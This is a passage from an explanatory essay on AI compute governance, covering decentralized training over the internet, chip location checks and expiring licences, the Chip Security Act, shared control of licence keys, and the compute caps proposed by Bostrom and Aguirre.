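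The example leaves out better chips, which would shorten the group's wait. If the computing power that a given sum buys kept doubling every two years, the threefold yearly fall would become more than fourfold, and the wait would shrink from 4.5 years to 3.4. The example also leaves out a second source of AI chips, such as the one China is trying to build, which would make small clusters easier to buy.

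But developing a model takes more than one successful run. Large developers first try out ideas in many smaller runs, and a group whose 16 chips are busy all year has none left for experiments. It would have to follow published recipes, and the leading companies keep some of their best methods secret. Training data is also expensive. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it, according to Epoch AI, so a group may still lack the data it needs to train with fewer chips.

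### Why slow connections limit decentralized training

Training is a long series of small corrections to a model. In the most common arrangement, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and works on its own batch of text. It calculates a gradient, a list of proposed corrections with one number for each parameter. All the groups must combine their gradients before they continue. In a data center they do this several times a second, according to *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer.

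Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long training would take over household connections, which typically upload about 60 megabits a second. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters. At 32 bits per parameter, a household would need about eight days to send one gradient and receive the combined result. Training the model requires about 235,000 such exchanges, which would take about 5,000 years.

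Developers can reduce this traffic in several ways. With DiLoCo, a method published in 2023, each site trains alone for up to 500 steps and then shares its accumulated changes, which cuts traffic by up to 500-fold with little loss of quality. Sites can also round the numbers they send to 8 or 4 bits, or send only the largest changes and save the rest for later. If 500 steps between exchanges and 4-bit rounding combined perfectly, the 5,000 years would shrink to about 15 months. Sites can also keep computing while the data travels.

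These savings require extra compute. With DiLoCo, going from one site to eight wastes about a third of the compute. Epoch AI extrapolates that training across 10,000 sites would take about six times as many FLOP as training in a single data center to reach the same model quality. It still expects much larger training runs over the internet to be technically feasible, though nobody has tested all these methods together at scale.

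Pluralis Research, a company that develops decentralized training, divides the model itself among participants. Each participant's computer holds only a few layers, so consumer graphics cards with little memory can take part. The computer compresses its intermediate results up to a hundredfold and passes them to the next one. The method suits larger models better, because widening a layer increases computation faster than it increases the data sent between computers. *Agora* (2026) describes the company's system, in which no participant ever holds the full weights.

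Teaching a model to reason needs less communication between chips than pre-training. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to favor the best attempts. Scattered computers can generate the attempts using slightly outdated copies of the model. In *INTELLECT-2*, Prime Intellect announced a run of this kind that anyone could join. The run improved an existing model with 32 billion parameters, and more than 800 machines contributed, according to Epoch AI. The machines that generated attempts used four times as much compute as those that adjusted the model.

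Large companies have a different reason to split a training run, since few places can supply several gigawatts of power. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a 10-gigawatt run could use a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, but predicts that developers will build larger single sites first. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats such company runs separately from community training over the internet. The distinction matters for control because each of the dozen sites would still need over 800 megawatts and be easy to find, while a group that wanted to avoid monitoring could pool household computers, which would not be easy to find.

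### The largest decentralized runs

The table shows some of the largest public runs that pre-trained a model over the internet. The figure for Pluralis-8B comes from the 6 × N × D rule.

| Model | Parameters | Training FLOP | Who could take part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | Approved participants |
| Consilience (Nous Research) | 40 billion | At most about 6 × 10^23 | Approved participants |
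| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI) | 72 billion | More than any earlier run, according to its developers | Anyone |
| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis Research) | 8.6 billion | About 2.6 × 10^22 | Anyone |

INTELLECT-1 performs about as well as a small model released around the same time and trained with similar compute, so spreading the work over many sites seems not to have hurt quality much. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports results competitive with those of models trained in one cluster, including the 65-billion-parameter K2. The paper acknowledges that the comparison is not fully controlled, since the models differ in data and training methods.

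0G Labs (2026), a company that sells decentralized computing, disputes Covenant's record. By its own account, it trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025 over one-gigabit-per-second connections, and it began a public retraining in March 2026. The parameter count doesn't show how much compute the run used.

Many participants can still add up to little compute. Pluralis-8B was trained over 40 days on 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards. Based on the run's working rate, about 25 H100s could have done the same work in the same time.

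Prime Intellect's later work suggests that decentralized training is not always worth the trouble. INTELLECT-3, a larger reasoning run than INTELLECT-2, was centralized. The company's blog in May and June 2026 was mostly about agents, evaluations and post-training.

At the end of 2025, the largest decentralized training runs had used about a thousandth of the compute of a frontier model such as xAI's Grok 4, according to Epoch AI. Their compute had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier runs. If both rates continued, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that volunteers and small companies can gather enough chips to do so this decade.

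Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, simulates proteins for medical research. At its peak it could have supplied about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, as much as it takes to train the GPT-4-sized model in the example above and twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The Bitcoin network's machines and buildings are worth about $30 billion, enough to buy AI hardware for a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. But people join the Bitcoin network because it pays them, and a training project would have to offer a comparable reward.

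Covenant AI's network already had an effective speed of 9 × 10^17 FLOP a second, the equivalent of 3,000 H100s. If the network could sustain that speed, a training run would pass the EU's threshold in a little over four months. Regulators could still approach the company that organizes the run, but a check on large data centers might miss the run itself.

### Reasoning, distillation and published weights

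Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, so part of their ability comes from compute used at run time. On some science and mathematics tests, early reasoning models gained about as much as they would have from ten times more training compute, according to an estimate cited by Epoch AI. A threshold on training compute doesn't measure this gain.

Qwen3-30B-A3B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, used about a tenth of the training compute of a model Alibaba had released 7.5 months earlier and outperformed it, but it cost more to run because it wrote much longer answers. A group with few chips can therefore run fewer copies, which matters most for harms that need many copies, such as mass fraud. That limit may not prevent an individual attack. Scher cites a study in which language models produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each.

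In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example from language processing, kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities with 3 percent of its training compute. Efficiency estimates usually include only the small model's compute, so part of the measured progress depends on large training runs by others.

A small group that relies on distillation needs access to a stronger model, which the company running that model can refuse. Anthropic reportedly cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude. Like controls on chips, controls on access could slow such groups from catching up, but only if the strongest models remain available solely through a company's online service.

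Many groups don't need to train their own model. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, trailed the frontier by about four months. A group that waits for one can have a strong model in months. The group with 16 H100s would have to wait more than a year before starting to train a GPT-4-sized model, even at the fastest rate in the table, and the run would then take another year.

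Chip controls cannot bring back published weights. Anyone who has downloaded a copy can keep it, share it and run it on a small number of chips. But the developers of the strongest open-weight models also need large clusters to train them, so governments could use control of those clusters to require safety tests before publication. The four-month lag also depends on a few companies choosing to publish their models, and it would grow if they stopped.

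### Does control of the largest clusters still help?

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, accept that AI capabilities spread but think that overseeing the largest developers can still address the worst risks, at least for a time. Cheaper training has an access effect, meaning that more people can reach a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. It also has a performance effect, meaning that everyone gets more from the same budget. A better algorithm that lets someone with 16 chips match an old model also lets the owner of 100,000 chips train a much stronger one.

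Large developers have also increased their spending faster than others, so new dangerous abilities would probably appear first at a few companies that governments can identify. Pilz and colleagues want governments to prepare before these abilities spread. A company whose model can find flaws in software could help fix them before weaker models find them too. In the 16-chip example, governments would have between one and eight years before the group could start training, if the leader keeps its weights secret. They would have much less time if developers published strong models within months.

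The argument is strongest where harm depends on how an attacker's AI compares with the defender's. A hacker's model is less dangerous if defenders have already used a better model to fix the flaws the hacker is looking for.

Relying on stronger models for defense fails when a certain level of ability is dangerous in itself. A model that can help a novice make a deadly pathogen can still do so after better models appear. Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may greatly favor attackers, so stronger models might not give defenders adequate protection. The same could be true of a model that humans cannot control, since better models elsewhere would not necessarily make it controllable.

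To keep such an ability out of reach, regulators would have to lower the compute threshold as algorithms improve, unless governments also restricted research on the algorithms. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^25 FLOP to train today, which 3,900 H100s can supply in 100 days. If the required compute fell sixfold a year, 39 H100s could train it in the same time after about two and a half years. It would take a little over four years to reach that point if the requirement fell threefold a year, and about twenty months if it fell 16-fold. Once so few chips were enough, authorities would have to track universities, small companies and individuals as well as large data centers, and hardware control would begin to resemble the broad surveillance it was supposed to avoid.

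## Chips that need permission to run

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into a chip that reports or limits where or how the chip is used. Such mechanisms could spare officials some of the work of tracking small groups of chips. Ansari (2026) catalogues twenty of them in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and says that policy proposals often invoke them but engineers have examined few.

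### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

Advanced AI chips contain a secret cryptographic key that differs from chip to chip. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, can send a chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and returns it, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so

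distance in kilometers ≤ 100 × reply time in milliseconds

If a server in Singapore gets a reply over fiber in 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 kilometers. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometers away, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds by fiber, or 17 by a perfectly direct radio link. A slow reply is only weak evidence that the chip is far away, because the network may be busy.

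With several landmark servers, an operator can estimate where the chip is as well as how far away it could be. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes comparing the delays with past measurements and picking the most likely location. These estimates are more precise but easier to fool. A smuggler with a fast private line could make a chip look closer than it is, and one who took over a landmark server could falsify the times, as Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026).

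The estimated cost is under $1 million for the firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip, and $2.5 to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Developers have already built a rudimentary version for the H100. The check starts only when somebody installs the chip and connects it to a network, so it would not reveal a theft from a warehouse until the chip failed to report.

It would still catch tricks that fool human visitors, such as replica servers, because a replica cannot sign a random number. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with smuggling chips to China. The men allegedly showed inspectors non-working replica servers with the right labels.

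### Licences that expire

A manufacturer could also make a chip that needs a regularly renewed licence to keep running normally. The licence is a short message, signed by a regulator or the manufacturer, that covers a period or an amount of computing. The chip checks the signature and shuts down or slows when the licence runs out. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) calls this offline licensing because the owner can load the licence without connecting the chip to the regulator. It proposes adding a minimal version through a firmware update, possibly within a year, to chips that already have certain common security features.

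An owner might defeat the update by reinstalling older firmware. The H100 appears to have some protection against this, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges that this protection is probably not secure enough and that the function could require new chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of small security blocks into each future chip, each of which would check for a current authorization, so that an attacker could not bypass the control by defeating a single part.

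iPhones already refuse unauthorized apps, and some commercial hardware needs an operating licence. But CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) points out that manufacturers rarely design these protections to withstand a well-funded attacker who has the chip in a laboratory. Chips that show signs of tampering may be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally, but elsewhere the chips have to resist tampering. CNAS estimated that leading firms could achieve adequate security in 18 months to four years, so a firm that began in December 2026 would finish between mid-2028 and late 2030.

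The most ambitious version is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a study commissioned by the British public research funder ARIA, develops the idea. A secure processor beside the AI chip would check each computation against a set of rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run. The earlier *flex HEGs memo* (2024) requires that nobody can bypass the check without permanently destroying the chip, even by sophisticated physical tampering, and that the people in charge can change the rules without changing the hardware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers both new chips and hardware added to existing ones. If the strong version worked, regulators would no longer need to know where a chip was, because it would follow the rules anywhere.

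### Capping how many chips can connect

A chipmaker could sell chips in fixed sets that exchange data quickly within the set but slowly with anything outside it. RAND, an American research organization, proposed this in 2024, and rebuilding.tech's *conditional export controls on ai chips* suggests making it a condition of export.

At the working rate used earlier, a set of 256 H100s supplies about 7.7 × 10^16 FLOP a second. It would need some 41 years for a training run of 10^26 FLOP but only about 15 days for one of 10^23 FLOP, so the cap does not prevent the training of small specialized models. The cap also hardly affects anyone who runs a finished model.

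Decentralized training weakens the cap further. With a method such as DiLoCo, a developer might join forty sets over slow connections and accept some wasted compute. The speed limit therefore has to be very low to have much effect, and it has to keep falling as these methods improve.

### Attesting what a chip ran

Attestation is a signed statement from a chip about itself. Google uses it to check that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers. The same technique could let a developer prove how much compute or which data a training run used, without revealing the data. The chip would run the computation inside a protected area that its owner cannot alter, and sign a summary of the result.

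CNAS thinks developers could use this to credibly report runs above a legal threshold. But proving what thousands of chips did together over three months is much harder than proving what one chip loaded. A developer could also leave some chips out of the report, so someone else would still need to know how many it owns.

| Function | Available by late 2026 | Still missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Location check | Prototype on the H100; Nvidia's own software | Servers that rival governments trust; cover during shipping |
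| Expiring licence | Licences on other commercial hardware; a firmware design for AI chips | Resistance to an owner with a laboratory |
| Connection cap | Chips with reduced interconnect speed, such as the H800 | Sets that an owner cannot rejoin; an answer to decentralized training |
| Attestation | Proof of a chip's identity and software | Proof of a whole training run across thousands of chips |

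### The Chip Security Act and the H20

Congress has focused on the location check. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. It would require chipmakers to track advanced chips abroad and notify the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users, according to Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen (2026), in *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*. The bill would not require chipmakers to make the chips switch off.

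The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The department would choose the mechanism and could settle for periodic audits at the buyer's site instead of signal delays. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, sensibly objects that periodic inspections give an owner time to move things before the inspectors come, so they should be random or at very short notice.

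By 11 November 2026 the Chip Security Act was in the Senate's version of the annual defense bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that leaders needed to put it in the final text, Eastland reports. Congress had not yet passed the defense bill when she wrote, so the act was not law.

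The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that of course they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review. The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

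Nvidia had by then confirmed that it was developing software to estimate a chip's location from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Its fleet management software, Fleet Intelligence, was optional at first. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that specialized AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, which can track the location of chips for US government audits.

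On 31 July 2025, shortly after Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip. The agency cited American lawmakers' demands for tracking functions and claimed that the technology to locate Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was already mature. It published no technical evidence. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any backdoor for remote access or control, and argued publicly that hackers could exploit a built-in kill switch.

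Nothing public shows that the H20 had such a function. But a buyer can't easily check a denial like Nvidia's, because a chip has billions of transistors and its firmware can change after the sale. The Chip Security Act then gave Chinese officials a reason to expect that later chips would have at least the tracking function. Any plan for licensed chips has to deal with buyers who suspect the chips contain hidden functions.

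### Who holds the key

A licence system uses a pair of cryptographic keys. Every chip stores the public key, which can only check signatures. The private key creates the signatures, so whoever holds it decides whether the chips run.

If the US government controlled the licences, it could act within days on evidence of a dangerous project, without persuading anyone. It could also switch off a customer's data centers during a tariff dispute. Export controls only affect future purchases, but an expiring licence affects chips the buyer has already bought and installed. This would be closer than any current chip control to the power governments have over SWIFT, and foreign governments would have no say in how it was used.

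CNAS's design lets either a manufacturer or a regulator renew the licences. Leaving the key with Nvidia would look more neutral, but it would give Nvidia power over its own customers, including some that design competing chips, and Nvidia would remain subject to American law. SWIFT's neutrality did not protect it from American pressure in 2018.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a different arrangement in the essay *d/acc* (2025). Industrial AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that lets it run only if it receives weekly signatures from all three of a set of major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. Consumer hardware would be exempt.

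The signatures would not name any device, so the same three would work on every chip in the world, and the bodies could not stop one country's chips while keeping another's running. Buterin suggests that chips could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that nobody can quietly alter. He wants the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment, and argues that having this ability would do developers little harm until then.

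He worries particularly about armies, because he thinks they are the most likely to cause a catastrophe with superintelligence and ordinary safety laws usually exempt them. A signature that works for all chips or none leaves much less room for exemptions. He also rejects the premise of export controls, that "we trust our side, but not the other side", and would rather limit everyone equally.

If the bodies can only permit all chips or none, they could not stop one reckless company or one shipment of smuggled chips without also stopping hospitals, because all the chips would accept the same signatures. Such a system is therefore useful only in an emergency, and the people in charge might hesitate too long to use it.

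### Two of three, or three of three

The United States and its allies might dominate body A, China might dominate body B, and body C might be a scientific organization. The rule can require signatures from all three or from any two.

| | One holder | Two of three | Three of three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can stop all chips | The holder | Any two together | Any one |
| Who can keep them running against objections | The holder | Any two together | Nobody |
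| If one body leaves and stops signing | Chips stop if the holder leaves | Chips run only if both others sign | Chips stop when the last signatures expire |

If chips need all three keys to run, A can pause the world's AI alone when it sees a danger that B and C deny. It can also threaten a pause to win concessions on something else, although its own chips would stop too. If two keys are enough, A can do neither alone. But if C usually sides with A, B's key makes little difference. China would hardly accept being in B's position, and the United States would not accept it either.

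Suppose, for illustration, that each body has a 70 percent chance of recognizing a real danger and refusing to sign, independently of the others. If the chips need all three signatures, the chance of a pause is 1 − 0.3^3, or 97 percent. If they need only two of three, it is 78 percent. Suppose also that in any ordinary week each body has a 1 percent chance of failing to sign because of a strike or a computer fault. The chips would then stop needlessly about once every eight months if they need all three signatures, and about once in 64 years if they need two. A real system would need spare signatures issued some weeks ahead, which would delay a pause by the same number of weeks.

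A member's departure is harder to handle. If the chips require two of the three keys, each remaining body gains a veto it didn't have before. If they require all three, the others must replace the lost key quickly, but the chips still check for the old one. Nobody can replace keys that are fixed in the silicon. If a firmware update can replace the keys, whoever signs firmware updates can overrule all three bodies.

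The same problem affects every flexible design. CNAS's security module would force users to install patched firmware, which helps protect against hackers but gives whoever writes the firmware final control over the chip. Rules that decision-makers can change without new hardware are more adaptable and, for the same reason, easier to take over. A shared system would need to require the same shared signatures for updates as for licences.

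### Objections and replies

A system that can stop millions of chips is a target for attackers. A flaw might let an owner keep running without a licence, or let an attacker stop everyone else's chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* concedes that research has not yet established that chips can resist physical attacks by states, and it calls for stronger privacy protection for owners. Defenders reply that operators can patch flaws and that evasion only needs to be expensive, since a smuggler who must open and alter every chip in a laboratory will struggle to supply a large cluster. This reply addresses evasion but not sabotage, where one successful attack could be enough. A simple location check is therefore a safer first step than an off-switch.

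Older chips would lack the new functions. If the world's stock keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, chips that existed in January 2026 will make up 9 percent of it two years later. But one percent of those older chips, about 150,000 H100-equivalents, could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in under four weeks. The older chips will also wear out slowly. A study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center found that the center replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year.

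Avellar and Grunewald describe a check that works on any chip with a serial number. An official picks serial numbers at random and gives the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. A chip in Shenzhen could hardly reach the embassy in Kuala Lumpur in time. Officials would first need a register of chips and staff who can spot a serial number moved from one chip to another.

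Buyers who dislike the functions may turn to other suppliers. In 2024 CNAS expected that a small number of allied countries could put the functions into all cutting-edge chips, but a Chinese company that fears a remote off-switch may prefer Huawei's weaker processors. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (CNAS, 2024) argues that export bans are hard to target well, and Washington could attract such buyers by relaxing the bans for chips that limit their own use. Buterin's equal treatment could also help, but only if Chinese manufacturers install the same trusted chip, which would require Beijing's agreement.

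Buterin calls the scheme a stopgap. He expects that a laptop will probably be able to do what a supercomputer could do five years earlier, and he wants to use the delay to build defenses against cyberattacks, engineered diseases and manipulation. He would try legal liability for AI harms first, and turn to the pause mechanism only if convinced that liability was too weak.

A key split among three bodies may not stay split. No government can forge the missing signatures for chips already in use, a stronger guarantee than a treaty gives. But a government with authority over the designer or the factory could order a different key for the next generation. If the stock kept growing at its recent pace, chips under the old key would make up only 30 percent of the total after one year. Threatening the staff or bank accounts of one body would work faster. If all three signatures are required, that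 would be enough to stop every chip, though not to keep a dangerous project running. Independent laboratories could take random chips apart and publish which keys they contain, so a key change could not happen secretly, but someone would still have to object to it.

Rival states might also avoid relying on each other's chips. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on the forum LessWrong, proposes a way to verify AI computing that could be added to existing data centers. A commenter replied that the two sides would at minimum need chip tracking that both trusted, because otherwise a government could work with its own companies to build data centers hidden from the other side. The author agreed, and thought the solutions were more political than technical.

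## Capping computation instead of watching people

Supporters of hardware control hope it can prevent a catastrophe without a world authority or universal surveillance. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) explains why the world might otherwise need both.

### Bostrom's case for surveillance

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later found that a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by running a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have kept this secret for long, because other physicists would have made the same discovery. Governments could not have removed all the glass, metal and batteries. Even in Bostrom's optimistic version, extortionists,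 nihilists and curious people destroy many cities, and everyone else lives with informers, police raids and harsh punishments for owning the materials.

Nuclear bombs turned out to be hard to make, but some later invention, perhaps in biotechnology, might not be. Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world changes in certain ways. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity, or the loss of more than half the world's economic output for over a decade. He traces the danger to three present conditions. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law. They also cannot reliably cooperate when vital security interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even if doing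 so badly harmed them.

Bostrom doubts that anyone could change those motives enough. Where one attacker can do the damage, he guesses that halving the number of willing attackers would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent. That leaves preventive policing good enough to catch nearly every attacker in advance, and global governance strong enough to make every state provide it. Bostrom compares a state that would refuse in order to protect its citizens' privacy to a failed state that shelters terrorists.

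As an example of such policing, he describes a "freedom tag" that everyone wears around the neck. Its cameras and microphones constantly stream video and audio to computers, which look for suspicious activity and alert officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1 percent of the world's economic output in total.

Bostrom does not recommend the tag. He leaves open whether his hypothesis is true and whether more surveillance would be good on balance. He also warns that if a harmful ideology took over a world government, political progress might end permanently. *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) is much more critical and treats the hypothesis as the most dramatic sign so far of where uncritically embracing security thinking can lead.

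Bostrom grants that restricting materials works well against some threats, but not when the ingredients are already widely available. Whether AI calls for anything like the freedom tag therefore depends on whether its ingredients are scarce, like uranium, or common, like glass.

### Aguirre's two caps

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which works on the dangers of powerful technologies, thinks they are more like uranium. In *Close the Gates* (2023) he argued that humanity should choose not to build general AI that surpasses people. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his later essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he proposes two limits:

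- No model may take more than 10^27 FLOP to train.
- No AI system may run at more than 10^20 FLOP a second.

The training cap is ten times the threshold in the American state laws. A developer would need about 390,000 H100s, costing nearly $10 billion, to reach it in 100 days. The speed cap equals the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. It applies to systems that become more capable through heavy computation at run time or by connecting many models, which a training cap alone would not cover. Governments could adjust both caps, and developers would have to report models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP or run at more than 10^18 FLOP per second.

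An appendix to *Keep the Future Human* describes how to count a model's computation. The total for a distilled model includes the computation used to train the larger model, so a developer could not get under the cap by distilling a model that exceeded it. Discarded trial runs do not count.

Aguirre says none of this requires "privacy-shattering surveillance". So few firms make advanced chips and the machines used to produce them that checking compliance would need the cooperation of only "a handful of large companies". The rules would cover only fairly large clusters, so most people who buy computers would notice nothing. The companies would report measurements of chip use without handing over data or models, and outsiders could inspect the measurement software. Ordinary law would enforce the caps, with chip functions such as location checks and expiring licences as a backup. Keep the Future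 Human predicts elsewhere that AI built as a tool for people would still be an enormous industry.

The United States and China would first have to decide, each for its own reasons, not to build superintelligence. They would then agree with other countries on how to verify the limits. National governments could enforce the rules, so the plan does not need a world body. But Aguirre also endorses *A Narrow Path*, a proposal to put all frontier AI development under a single international entity. His only reservation is that it would take even more political will and coordination.

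Aguirre concedes several drawbacks. The caps address only part of the risk, and he relies on strict legal liability and licensing for human-level systems that stay below them. As chips get faster, the rules will apply to smaller clusters and eventually to single chips. Better algorithms may force governments to lower the caps, or make compute useless as a measure of danger. He cites a study of image recognition in which the required compute fell 2.5-fold a year, and says that at this rate a cap "would not be a useful one for very long". Most estimates of this rate for language models are higher. He also expects complaints about privacy whatever guarantees are offered, and admits that within a country his plan "looks a lot like a nationalization of computation". He would still prefer that to a merger between governments and the leading AI companies.

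### Exempting consumer hardware

Sastry and colleagues draw a similar boundary, applying rules to data-center AI chips and very large clusters but not to consumer devices. They estimate that in 2022 data-center AI chips made up less than 1 percent of chips made with processes of 7 nanometers or below, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips.

AI now takes up much more of the most advanced chip production. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 12 percent of the processor wafers made with 3-to-5-nanometer processes in 2025. This figure measures wafers, while the 2022 figure counts chips, and an AI chip takes up far more of a wafer than a phone processor does, so the two are not directly comparable. SemiAnalysis estimates that AI accounts for just under 60 percent of output on TSMC's 3-nanometer process in 2026 and could reach 86 percent in 2027, as reported in The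 Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*.

A rule restricting all advanced factories would affect both AI and phones. Controls on high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging would target AI more precisely, because phones and laptops use almost none of either. In 2025, the same four companies took more than 90 percent of both the world's high-bandwidth memory and TSMC's advanced packaging.

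The boundary may not hold. Sastry and colleagues warn that nothing fundamental prevents a developer from linking many gaming graphics cards to train a model. In 2024 they considered this infeasible across scattered machines, but Pluralis Research has since trained a small model mostly on such cards.

### Uranium and chips

In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, David Schneider-Joseph argues that a common case for slowing AI depends on how governments enforce the delay. According to that case, slowing AI would greatly reduce the risk of human extinction while only briefly delaying AI's benefits.

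It is easier to check how uranium is used than how AI chips are used, although supporters of strict chip controls often point out that the world already controls uranium. In large quantities, uranium has only two main uses, bombs and electricity. Inspectors can make sure that it goes to power stations, and nobody has to watch the people and businesses that use the electricity. AI chips are about as general-purpose as other computer chips, so an inspector who knows where a chip is still doesn't know whether somebody is using it for something dangerous.

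Yonadav Shavit, who proposed ways to check AI training runs in 2023, had hoped for a mechanism that would identify only the excessively risky computations and leave other users their privacy and freedom. Schneider-Joseph spent months searching for such a mechanism and concluded that it probably doesn't exist. He sees no real precedent for it in the history of computing. He describes himself as an expert on the computations involved and says he played a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls. He is unlikely to have missed an easy solution, but his failed search doesn't prove that none exists.

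He also objects that strict controls on a resource as important as the world's chips would make whoever ran them very powerful. With democracy in retreat in many places, political leaders could use the controls to make their own rule permanent. Schneider-Joseph thinks the resulting future could be worse than no future at all, and that the controls would probably create more risk than they removed. He gives no estimate of either risk, so the comparison is a personal judgment. He accepts milder measures, including some export controls and customer checks by cloud providers.

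The record of nuclear safeguards supports his point about uses. Sastry and colleagues describe these safeguards as a kind of accounting in which governments and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) track who produces nuclear material, where it goes and what becomes of it. They find the comparison with AI encouraging but admit that enriched uranium has fewer uses than a capable model. They also note that a chip is more like the centrifuge that enriches uranium than the uranium itself. Inspectors can tell how close a uranium sample is to weapons grade by measuring its enrichment. They have no comparable test for a model, and the compute used to train it is only a rough substitute.

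Nuclear safeguards give less support to his fear of authoritarian rule. In decades of operation, they have not given the IAEA power over any government. The agency can inspect and report, but it has no police force and cannot cut off a country's electricity. The system is unequal, since nine states have nuclear weapons and most others have promised not to build them, but it isn't a tyranny. This is good evidence that inspectors who only count and report are fairly safe, but much weaker evidence about a body that could shut down chips, because a country can generate electricity without uranium but has no substitute for computing.

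Making nuclear bomb material takes large plants and a lot of energy, and AI development may not face a comparable obstacle. Bostrom advises against research on enriching uranium with lasers because it could let countries make the material in smaller plants with less energy. More efficient algorithms similarly let developers train a given model in smaller data centers. But AI companies want those algorithms for ordinary commercial reasons, so research on them would be far harder to discourage.

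### Who is affected as the cap falls

The table shows how many H100s it would take to reach each training cap in 100 days, at the working rate used earlier. It also shows how many clusters of that size the world's 15 million H100-equivalents could have formed in January 2026.

| Training cap | H100s needed | Possible clusters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^27 FLOP | 390,000 | 39 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 39,000 | 390 |
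| 10^25 FLOP | 3,900 | 3,900 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 390 | 39,000 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 39 | 390,000 |

Under Aguirre's cap, inspectors would have had to watch at most 39 such clusters, plus some smaller ones that could reach the cap by running longer. Nearly all would belong to large companies or governments. Aguirre is right that this requires little surveillance, and Schneider-Joseph's warning about the privacy of "all people and industries" does not apply to this cap.

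At 10^23 FLOP his warning is much more convincing, because universities, start-ups and hospitals may own 39 H100s. Roughly 500 consumer machines like those in the Pluralis run could do the same work, so regulators would have to give up either the consumer exemption or reliable enforcement of the cap.

The number of clusters to watch could grow quickly. If governments lowered the cap threefold a year to keep up with better algorithms, while the world's stock of chips kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the number of possible clusters would rise about tenfold a year, from 39 to roughly 390,000 in four years. Even if the cap stayed at 10^27, the number would pass 400 in two years. Aguirre expects the caps to become harder to maintain and defends them as a way to gain time.

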